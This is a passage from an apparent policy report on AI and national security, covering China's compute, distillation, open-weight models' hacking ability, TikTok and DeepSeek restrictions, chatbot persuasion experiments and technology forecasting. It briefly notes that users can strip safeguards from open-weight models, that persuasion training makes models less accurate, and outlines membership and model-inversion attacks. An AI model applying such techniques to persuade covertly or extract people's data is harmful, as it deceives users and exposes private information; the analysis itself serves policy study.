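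These comparisons count chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate this number by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Some chips can't sustain their peak speed because of limits in their memory or software, so the measure may overstate what Huawei's chips achieve in practice.

China has abundant energy but a limited supply of chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) calculates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get at home in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia, because Nvidia's processors perform far more computation per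 gigabyte of memory.

However, a state can use chips it doesn't make. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that China has remote access to foreign cloud computing equal to a million H100s in 2026, which could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity, so comparing the data centres in each country understates what Chinese companies can use. Exports could also narrow the gap. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, argues that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

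Governments can block exports and cloud access much more easily than they can stop ideas from spreading. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A nine-month lead is short compared with the decades a submarine stays in service, but it could be valuable in a fast-moving field such as hacking.

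Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring both how much compute a state has and how quickly it could redirect that compute in an emergency. A country that uses most of its chips to run public chatbots may have less compute available in a crisis than a smaller rival that has prepared to commandeer its own data centres.

### Why leads wear away

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to reproduce its answers. Because the student learns from worked examples, it doesn't have to discover every pattern in raw data. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points out that controls on chips don't prevent distillation, because the developer needs only the teacher's answers, which an ordinary account can supply.

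Distillation costs more than Elbaum's example suggests. Elbaum cites a Stanford team that in 2023 spent $600 on a model with abilities similar to one that had cost $82,000 to train. The $600 doesn't include the cost of training Meta's Llama, which the team used as the starting point for its model, Alpaca. The team then trained it to follow instructions using answers written by an OpenAI model. A Chinese developer that wants to match frontier models still needs a strong model to start from and the compute to train it further.

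Elbaum thinks distillation is a major reason the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a public leaderboard, fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in 2026. But Arena ranks chatbots by which answers people prefer, and these rankings can fail to show differences on harder work. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 vulnerabilities in browser software. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of about 20 of the vulnerabilities, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

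In hacking, however, the gap closes within months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that Moonshot's next model, whose weights came out in November, is about equal to a Claude model from June on three new cyber ranges. In July AISI put the lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025, and its latest results suggest that this lag has broadly held. If it continues to hold, then between about March and June 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model.

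Using a given capability is also getting cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's median break-in on Zero Energy cost $429, and its successor's cost 61% less. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. More states can therefore afford to follow a few months behind the leader, though fewer can afford to lead. The leader keeps its advantage only while it keeps paying for the next model, and only in tasks where a few months' difference matters.

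Elbaum wants the Pentagon to station staff inside AI companies and to get exclusive access to models with breakthrough capabilities before their public release. That would protect a head start for a while, because rivals can't distil a model without seeing its answers. But Pruet and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who compares offering AI to a military with offering a feast to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". A few months of exclusive access would be of little use to an organisation that takes longer than that to put a model to use.

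### States that rent their models

Most states are neither leaders nor close followers in developing foundation models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the compute for developing and running frontier models, which leaves every other state dependent on foreign companies to some degree. These states can have disputes over a supplier's terms, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, but they also have to worry about the supplier's government.

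In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

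Such a cut-off may do limited immediate damage to a country's security, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings that a government can fix without a frontier model. The danger grows as defenders rely more on these models. A hospital network that depends on a foreign model to find its vulnerabilities could lose that protection while attackers keep using open-weight models.

Few states can solve the problem by training their own frontier model, because the costs are rising so fast. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper measures: negotiating guarantees of access, running models on computers within the country, pooling resources with neighbours, training specialists and improving ordinary cyber security. Running a model domestically helps only if the state has the model's weights, which means much of this plan relies on open-weight models.

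Even the United States has reasons to want open models. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, written when Llama was a leading open model, argued that the Pentagon could avoid depending on one vendor if several companies could modify and maintain the same model. It compared this kind of access to having the technical data an army needs to repair a helicopter. The US Army once turned down a bid $3.6 billion cheaper because it fell short on requirements for such data.

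For smaller states, open-weight models have become more capable but also more politically awkward, because Chinese companies now lead in them. An American ally that built its cyber defences on Moonshot's Kimi would avoid American licensing rules by relying on a model from China, America's main rival. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, the ally could keep running the copy it had downloaded, but at the present pace that copy would be well behind the frontier within a year.

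## When does consumer AI matter for security?

Consumer AI can affect a state's security directly, by influencing the people who use it or collecting data about them. It can also affect security indirectly, when consumer products supply money, engineers, data or hardware to other kinds of AI. Governments have argued mostly about the direct effects, especially those of TikTok, but the indirect effects have probably done more to change the balance of power.

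### TikTok and the evidence for a ban

TikTok's recommendation algorithm picks short videos for each user and learns from everything that user watches, follows or comments on. According to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the app had more than 170 million users in the United States, and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, developed the algorithm in China. Chinese law obliges ByteDance to help with intelligence work and to let the government access private data the company holds. American officials feared that China would use the app to collect data on Americans and to manipulate their feeds covertly.

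The public evidence shows that China could do these things, but not that it has. In 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had looked up journalists' TikTok data while trying to find the source of leaks. This proved that staff could misuse the data, but not that the Chinese state had done so. The US government acknowledged in court that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the law anyway. In a passage that Missoula Current quotes, it accepted the government's fear about data as a reasonable inference "even if China has not yet leveraged its relationship with ByteDance".

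The government had also given the judges classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. Vadum (2025) reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch was pleased the court had not relied on it. Gorsuch also doubted that the law would achieve its aim, because a determined adversary could replace one surveillance app with another.

Acting on an inference makes sense when the danger is covert, because proof may never emerge. But the inference that China could misuse TikTok does not show how much damage that misuse would do, and an analyst needs to know this to compare TikTok with drones or frontier models.

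### From forced sale to government phones

Congress banned TikTok from federal devices in 2022. In 2024, a second law required ByteDance to give up control of the American app by January 19, 2025. It also barred any continuing "operational relationship", including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. President Trump postponed enforcement five times, and the Department of Justice assured Apple in writing that it had not broken the law by carrying the app.

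A new joint venture took over TikTok's American app in January 2026. Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%. In July the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that the venture was independent enough for TikTok's ban from federal devices to lapse. In August the White House budget director told agencies in a one-paragraph memo, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026), that staff could use TikTok on government devices.

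The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, took its facts about the safeguards from a letter by the venture's own lawyer. Two investors in rival companies and a former ByteDance employee dispute those facts in a lawsuit. In *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* (2026), they allege that ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture, and that its staff still receive aggregated data on American users. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the petitioners filed too late and have no standing to sue. Neither argument depends on whether the allegations are true. The case was still open in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

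The venture's lawyer wrote that the venture is retraining the algorithm on American data. How much this helps depends on who controls later changes. Covert steering would be difficult if ByteDance handed over the code once and engineers in the United States inspected it, but if ByteDance keeps supplying updates, each one gives it a new opportunity to add covert steering.

Critics such as Masnick, Bode and Gellis, in *bytedance*, a page of the blog Techdirt, conclude that the original alarm was baseless, because Americans still use the same app and ByteDance still owns part of it. But the government may have changed its position for political reasons, in which case the change is weak evidence about the danger either way. Some members of Congress remain worried. TikTok is due to answer questions about its algorithm and data at a House committee's roundtable on December 15, according to Kommersant's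 *The Information* (2026). Rozen (2026), in *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*, had reported that the American unit's security chief would appear in September, but that appearance did not take place.

### Why governments restricted DeepSeek's app

Governments moved faster against the chatbot app from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model startled American policymakers in January 2025. Within about two weeks, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and Taiwan and Australia barred the app from government systems. South Korea suspended new downloads in February. Its privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without their consent, and downloads resumed in April after the company changed its practices. In the United States, the Navy, NASA and several states restricted the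 app, but Congress did not force a sale as it had with TikTok.

Banning a consumer AI service from government devices is meant to protect official secrets, while a suspension under privacy law is meant to protect the public and can end when the company complies. Neither measure requires evidence that China has manipulated anyone.

A chatbot is arguably riskier for a government office than a video app, because an official may paste an entire confidential memo into it, while TikTok can collect data on what the official watches. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an agency can ban the company's app and still run the models on its own computers. Prompts then never reach China, but the models keep any political slant from their training. DeepSeek's models have tended to avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeat the Chinese government's line on them.

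### Wrong answers and changed minds

Chatbots often get the news wrong. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major accuracy problems in 20%. The assistants have since changed, so these rates may be out of date. The rates also don't measure how the answers affect readers, who may ignore a false answer or be persuaded by an accurate but one-sided one.

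*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) estimates that 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. In randomised experiments, people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained about as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the web. So chatbots can make many mistakes and still leave their users no worse informed than a web search would.

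But a chatbot can shift voters' views when someone instructs it to persuade them. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

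*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) examined what makes chatbots persuasive by testing 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models as much as 51% more persuasive, a bigger gain than from using larger models or tailoring arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

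These experiments measured attitudes rather than votes, mostly straight after a conversation that people had agreed to have. A hostile state would also have to attract voters to its chatbot or secretly alter one they already used. If it reached 5% of 150 million voters and switched 1% of those to its preferred candidate, it would switch 75,000 votes. The combined margin in the three states that decided the American election of 2016 was about 78,000. Each switched vote narrows a margin by two, so about 39,000 switches, divided suitably among those states, would have reversed the result. The operation could therefore have changed the outcome only if more than half of the voters it switched had lived in those three states.

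The evidence on feeds is mixed. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds in place of algorithmic ones for three months around the 2020 election. It found no significant change in their political attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered users' feeds on X for ten days to show fewer hostile partisan posts, and users' feelings towards the opposing party warmed by about two points out of 100. The second experiment is closer to what officials fear from TikTok, because someone deliberately adjusted the feed. It suggests that such an adjustment can have a small but measurable effect over ten days.

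### Personal data that ends up in military models

Data that consumer companies collect can also reach armed forces through foundation models. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that policymakers worried so much about AI-designed biological and chemical weapons that they neglected the military's existing use of AI for surveillance and targeting.

Khlaaf and colleagues start with the personal data that companies gather to target advertisements, tune feeds and answer searches. Developers scrape some of this data from the web or buy it from brokers, then use it to train commercial models, which retain traces of it. A military customer, or an adversary with an ordinary account, may then use such a model to draw conclusions about people who never agreed to any of this. An attacker may also recover training data by studying the model's answers. In a *membership attack*,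 the attacker tests whether a particular record was in the training data, and in a *model inversion attack*, the attacker reconstructs the data itself. Neither requires the model's weights. Khlaaf and colleagues write that no existing method reliably prevents these attacks, and that attempts to make a model "unlearn" a record can make the record easier to reconstruct.

They conclude that developers may need to remove personal data from training sets and that armed forces may need to keep their systems separate from commercial models. They also point out that American restrictions on transferring bulk personal data to rival states do not cover models trained on that data.

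*Mind the Gap* identifies a gap in those rules, but it relies on other people's research and includes no experiment in which a commercial model supplied a usable target. Its main wartime examples, Lavender and Gospel, are not foundation models, as Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge. A targeting officer also needs to know where someone is today, but a model's training data is months or years old. Buying current location data from a broker would usually work better than extracting old data from a model.

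Foundation models' ability to analyze new data is probably more dangerous than the data they retain from training. In one of the paper's examples, from 2024, someone combined smart glasses with a commercial face-recognition service, which found web pages showing a stranger's face. A language model then identified the stranger's name and job from those pages. Removing personal data from the model's training set would not have prevented this, because the information came from a live search.

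### How video games paid for AI chips

The *graphics processing unit* (GPU) is the clearest case of consumer products supplying strategic technology. Developers train most foundation models on this kind of chip, and Nvidia developed its GPUs mainly for video games. To draw a scene, a chip has to do the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels at once. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which a chip can also split into many small calculations and do at the same time.

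In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on 1.2 million pictures. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards. AlexNet won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. A university team could afford the hardware because gamers had paid for its development.

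Gaming was Nvidia's largest business for another decade. In the financial year that ended in January 2022, it brought in $12.5 billion, against $10.6 billion from data centres. Three years later, gaming brought in $11.4 billion and data centres $115 billion. AI development no longer depends on gamers' spending, so the place to look for the next such supply route is in consumer markets that are paying for a technology before it has serious military or industrial customers.

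Without video games, someone would probably still have built chips suitable for AI, since scientists also wanted fast parallel computing, but it would have taken longer or cost governments more. The link between games and AI has also complicated export controls. In October 2023 the United States extended its restrictions on chip sales to China to cover the RTX 4090, a gaming card powerful enough for AI work, and Nvidia responded with a slower version for Chinese customers.

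### From hobby quadcopters to military drones

Small drones followed a similar path. Smartphone makers had created a huge market for cheap cameras, motion sensors, satellite-navigation chips and batteries, and companies such as DJI of China used similar parts to build quadcopters for hobbyists and photographers. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) cites DJI's Mavic as a product that users put to a purpose its makers had not intended. Soldiers in Ukraine used it to scout, direct artillery and drop grenades, which gave small units a kind of air power that had once required an air force.

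The military use of consumer drones is evidence for the importance of consumer electronics more than of consumer AI. A basic quadcopter stays level with conventional control software, and specialist developers made the guidance modules that let later drones hold a target. But those modules would have been of little use without cheap camera drones to put them on.

A country that dominates a consumer market may gain leverage over armies that rely on its products. DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, though both armies kept obtaining its drones through resellers. China began restricting exports of some drones and components in 2023, and both armies still depend on Chinese parts.

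### Did China sacrifice its internet companies for "hard" technology?

Between late 2020 and 2021, China's government took action against many of its most successful consumer internet companies but largely left makers of chips, batteries and machinery alone. In *Why Is China Smashing Its Tech Industry?* (2021), the economics writer Noah Smith suggested that China's leaders wanted talent and money to move from apps to "hard" technologies that add to national power.

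China's leaders did favour manufacturing. In a speech that the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* published in late 2020, Xi Jinping praised China's online economy but called the real economy the foundation and said China must not abandon manufacturing. The five-year plan of 2021 also aimed to keep manufacturing's share of the economy broadly stable. But the government gave other reasons for the main measures, and most of those reasons are plausible even if there was no plan to move engineers into chipmaking.

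| Date | What the authorities did | Main official concern |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate | Financial risk |
| April 2021 | Fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan | Abuse of market power |
| July 2021 | Removed the ride-hailing app Didi from app stores | Data security |
| July 2021 | Banned profit-making tutoring in school subjects | Pupils' workload and families' costs |
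| August 2021 | Limited under-18s to three hours of online games a week | Addiction |

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang offers another explanation in *High Wire* (2024). She argues that Chinese regulators swing between leniency and severity. They let internet companies grow with little supervision for years, then competed to show their zeal when the leadership signalled a change. This explains the sudden burst of unrelated measures better than a single industrial strategy does. A preference for hard technology may still explain why the leadership tolerated the losses, which included more than $1 trillion in market value.

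If the aim was to favour strategic technology over consumer apps, foundation models soon made the distinction look doubtful. Alibaba developed Qwen, ByteDance developed Doubao and Tencent developed Hunyuan. These companies already had what a model developer needs, including data centres, experienced engineers, steady revenue and hundreds of millions of users. They also financed other developers. Alibaba spent about $800 million on a stake of roughly 36% in Moonshot, whose Kimi models later became among the world's strongest open-weight models.

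The government's attitude changed too. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Alibaba's founder Jack Ma, who had publicly criticized regulators before Ant's share sale was halted. A week later Alibaba said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years.

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so consumer companies were not the only route to a strong model. Their success also does not prove that the crackdown was a mistake. Some engineers who lost jobs in tutoring or gaming may have moved to more useful work, and antitrust action may have helped start-ups. Nobody can cleanly separate these effects from those of the pandemic and American chip controls. But if the government had broken up the country's consumer internet companies in 2021, it would have lost several of its leading model developers before realizing it needed them.

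### Did consumer products waste America's engineers?

Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska make a similar complaint about the United States in *The Technological Republic* (2025). They write that Silicon Valley developed by working with the government on national projects, but that a later generation of engineers turned to online advertising, shopping and photo-sharing apps. They want the software industry to return to defence and other public needs. Karp runs Palantir and Zamiska works there too, so their company would gain if the Pentagon and its engineers took this advice.

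Consumer companies compete with the state for skilled people, as civilian employers did for the US Army's electricians around 1910. An engineer who spends ten years getting people to click on advertisements can't spend those years building air defences, whatever benefits the industry later brings.

But the book's argument relies too much on the idea that the supply of talent is fixed and one side uses it up. High pay in consumer technology encouraged more people to study computer science, and consumer companies trained them to run very large systems. Advertising profits also paid for research with no immediate product. Researchers at Google, which made most of its money from search advertising, invented the transformer. Meta used money from social media to develop the Llama models, which armed forces in the United States and China later adapted.

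The harder problem for a government is getting access to what these companies produce. Google left Project Maven after its employees protested, but its Gemini model later became the first on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon got Gemini without having to draw Google's engineers away from consumer products.

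## How do governments identify the technologies that matter most?

China's government cracked down on its consumer internet companies in 2021, and several of them soon became leading developers of foundation models. Any government can misjudge a technology this way, because it has to choose what to fund, protect or restrict before it knows the outcome. Officials rely on lists, expert panels, counts of papers and patents, budgets, forecasting tournaments, war games and direct tests. These methods use different evidence, so the choice of method affects which kind of AI looks most important.

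### Official lists

The White House publishes a list of critical and emerging technologies, meaning advanced technologies that could matter for American national security. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2022), experts from 18 departments, agencies and White House offices spent a year on that edition. They named the subfields that their organisations thought might be critical, then agreed on a common text.

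In 2022, the US government's list of critical and emerging technologies included seven subfields of AI, among them deep learning, reinforcement learning and an undefined "next-generation AI". The National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024) dropped "next-generation AI" and added foundation models, large language models and other generative AI, more than a year after ChatGPT's public release. Officials may not have overlooked these models in 2022, since "deep learning" covers them, but nobody could have learned from that year's list that they were about to matter.

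A list that 18 organisations must agree on also tends to be long. The 2022 edition has 19 areas, including gas turbine engines and financial technologies, with two overlapping entries for networked sensing, one without subfields. The National Science and Technology Council states that the list sets no priorities for policy or funding, but readers look for them anyway. Mondaq's *White House Updates Critical and Emerging Technologies List*, a legal summary, describes the 2024 edition as placing "greater priority" on AI and data security.

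The Pentagon went the other way in November 2025. Emil Michael, its technology chief, cut its critical technology areas from 14 to six, arguing that 14 priorities amounted to none. Lopez (2025), in *War Department narrows technology development focus to half dozen areas*, names the six:

- applied AI
- biomanufacturing, which uses engineered organisms to make materials
- contested logistics, or supplying forces under attack
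- quantum and battlefield information dominance
- directed energy, meaning lasers and microwave weapons
- hypersonics, meaning weapons that manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound

Michael's staff told Breaking Defense that he used three criteria to choose the areas (*From lasers to logistics*, 2025). An area had to match Defense Secretary Hegseth's priorities, suit "sprints" that deliver something in 12 to 36 months, and need coordination at Michael's level. Because of the first criterion, the list is unlikely to reveal mistakes in Hegseth's priorities. The second excludes technologies whose main benefits are ten years away, however large those benefits may be.

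The cut was also less drastic than it sounds. Breaking Defense reports that Michael merged the old areas for quantum technology, next-generation wireless, and sensing and cyber into one, and kept all the officials who had run the original 14 areas. "Applied AI" ranges from office software to weapons, so the list doesn't show whether the Pentagon values chatbots above drone guidance.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Foreign analysts can use the draft to see what China thinks its rivals want and what it thinks it can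 still withhold. The draft is less useful for judging which technologies matter most, because it would exempt very important models such as the Kimi models whose weights Moonshot has already published.

### Expert panels and horizon scanning

*Horizon scanning* is the organised search for early signs of important developments. Scanners collect unusual results from journals, companies and conferences, and a panel of experts decides which deserve attention. Some panels use the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior scientist to disagree with a famous one. A good panel can recognise an important result before it has led to any sales, contracts or citations.

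NATO's *Science and Technology Trends 2025–2045* uses open sources and expert surveys to describe the next two decades. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* objects that NATO doesn't disclose how many experts it surveyed, how it chose them, or whether it used an iterative technique such as Delphi. Readers therefore can't tell whether a forecast reflects wide agreement or the views of a few enthusiasts.

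The critique also faults NATO for assuming that current trends will continue in a straight line and for neglecting sudden breaks, such as artificial superintelligence. It adds that treating AI and quantum technology as a contest between the United States and China overlooks other contenders, such as India, which has a $1.2 billion quantum programme. These complaints are reasonable, but the critique does not compare any NATO forecast with what happened, or show that the methods it prefers would have done better.

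Even an accurate forecast may have no effect. In 2018, Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, published a prediction that drones would spread rapidly on the battlefield by 2050. He told the committee for the National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, that his only mistake was expecting this to take longer. Yet the committee writes that Ukraine's use of drones surprised the United States.

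The National Academies found "no substantive evidence" that the Army's work on the future was integrated with its research. One forecasting programme, Focused Excursions, brings scientists and soldiers together every quarter to explore the technology of 2040 and beyond. Another, the Future Studies Program, develops the Army's concept of how it will fight. The two belong to separate commands and usually work at different levels of secrecy. Both exclude people from industry and universities, and scientists have trouble getting the reports. A third programme, the Mad Scientist Initiative, publishes all its work and involves outsiders, but it has few staff and no established route for turning its ideas into projects.

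### How accurate are long-range military forecasts?

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) tested forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020. It took 81 statements from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. One statement was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten senior Army scientists then judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, scoring it from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". A technology counted as existing if somebody had built and qualified a working system, put it on sale, or used it in operations, even experimentally.

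The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technology, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite a similar pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computing and communications were correct, compared with under 50% of the rest. One explanation is that computing was already getting cheaper and more powerful at a steady rate, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

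This record is encouraging for anyone forecasting AI, but the test was lenient. It measured whether a technology existed, not whether it had changed any war, so a forecaster could score well by naming things that laboratories had nearly finished. Kott and Perconti also removed vague statements and rewrote conditional ones as firm predictions, which makes the 81 statements more definite than what the forecasters wrote.

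Technology forecasts did much worse in a study that Kott and Perconti cite, which used a stricter test. Only 14% of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. To succeed, a forecast had to get the arrival year right to within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year, so a 20-year forecast could be wrong by at most six years. This stricter test may be more relevant to a defence ministry, which has to decide when to buy as well as what to buy.

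Neither test counts the technologies that nobody predicted. A score of 0.76 on 81 statements is equivalent to about 62 correct forecasts. If 120 important military technologies had appeared by 2020 and the forecasters had described 62 of them, they would have missed nearly half, and their score would still have been 0.76. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this limitation and say that a missed technology is as serious as a false alarm.

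### Counting papers, patents and contracts

The best-known count of research papers is the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. For each technology, ASPI's researchers search a database of papers and keep the most-cited 10%. They divide the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper by one Chinese and one American author gives each country half. They rate the risk of monopoly as high if one country has at least eight of the ten leading institutions and produces at least three times as much highly cited research as the runner-up.

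*ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (2024) found that China led in 57 of 64 technologies in 2019–2023, up from three in 2003–2007. As this shows, the method is good at revealing a slow build-up of skilled people and laboratories long before their work appears in weapons or products.

The method is much weaker on frontier models. A paper needs years to gather citations, and companies may stop publishing when their research becomes valuable. OpenAI described GPT-3's design in detail in 2020 but disclosed neither the size nor the training data of GPT-4 in 2023, so a count of papers would have understated the later, stronger model. The results also depend on the search terms. Nobody could have searched for papers using the term "foundation models" before August 2021, when researchers at Stanford University introduced it.

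Patents show what companies hope to sell, but patent offices usually publish applications only 18 months after filing. Software companies also keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them. Counts of papers and patents therefore show who has research capacity better than they show which recent result matters.

Contracts are a better guide than speeches to what armed forces will use, and can show where the two differ. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University searched about 66,000 procurement records of the Chinese military and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in 2020. But such records omit secret programmes and may miss open-weight models, which an army can download without buying anything. Contractors may also call ordinary software "AI" to win business.

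Budgets also draw attention to expensive technologies. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to spend $384.3 billion on procurement and research in the 2026 financial year. Lin is almost certain that less than 1% of this went to innovation driven by local units, though no detailed breakdown exists. Cheap drone modules show that a small project can have a large effect, but an analyst who ranked technologies by spending would have put them near the bottom.

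### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, organisers ask questions that will have a definite answer by a certain date. Participants give probabilities, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. A common measure is the *Brier score*, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability someone gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

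In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to achieve a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *Superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave an average of 2.3%, while AI specialists gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The average forecasts had Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 for guessing 50% (lower is better).

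One miss proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. But Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most groups had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

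These errors probably share a cause, since someone who underestimates the pace of progress will get many questions wrong. They are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of unrelated errors would be. Planners should widen the range of dates in AI forecasts, especially towards earlier ones, without assuming that the next surprise must also come early.

Forecasting tournaments are good for questions about timing, and AI is making them cheaper to run. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of the ten best forecasting programs statistically tied with ten professional forecasters. A ministry could use such programs to update thousands of forecasts every day. But somebody still has to think of the right questions, and questions about test scores, such as whether a model will score 90%, are much easier to settle than questions about power. There may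 never be a clear answer, for example, to whether language models will make Chinese headquarters plan better.

### War games and direct tests

In a war game, teams play the two sides in a conflict, and umpires or computer models decide the results of their moves. The game's designers must first specify what each weapon can do. CSIS played a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). American forces typically used up their long-range anti-ship missiles within days. Planners could have known the missile's range and the size of the stock beforehand, but the game showed how much both mattered and how valuable a larger stock would be.

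War games are less useful for technologies that don't exist yet, because designers have to invent performance figures for them, and those figures may determine who wins. Experts told the National Academies that traditional war games are suitable only for near-term technology. Yet many Army officials spoke as if games were their most important forecasting tool. The committee pointed out that players in a war game explore how forces might respond to a future that someone else has forecast. Games will therefore tend to favour a drone with a known hit rate over a foundation model whose effect on staff work nobody can quantify.

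Direct tests measure what a system can do. Testers choose a task, fix the conditions, run the system repeatedly and compare the results with those of people or older systems. Lin describes a test of an experimental algorithm for finding surface-to-surface missiles. Its developers had trained it on data from one sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, and it reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. In another trial, US marines evaded a system for detecting people by hiding under cardboard boxes, carrying a small tree and doing somersaults.

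Tests can provide the earliest hard evidence about a foundation model because testers can run them before anyone buys or uses the model. AISI could measure GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills without waiting for a real attack. But testers need access to the model, and a rival state will not let them test a secret one. They may also underestimate a model if they give it poor instructions or tools. Even an accurate test of capability does not show whether an army can use that capability.

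### Two frameworks for surprise

None of these methods can catch everything, so two American studies in 2026 examined what kinds of surprise remain. Langan Riekhof and Lin, writing for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, define a *strategic technological surprise* as a technological development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and requires a major response. They sort these surprises into six categories. The last column of the table, which is not part of their framework, gives the method most likely to provide warning, inferred from how the methods work.

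| What surprises people | Hoover's example | Most promising method |
|---|---|---|
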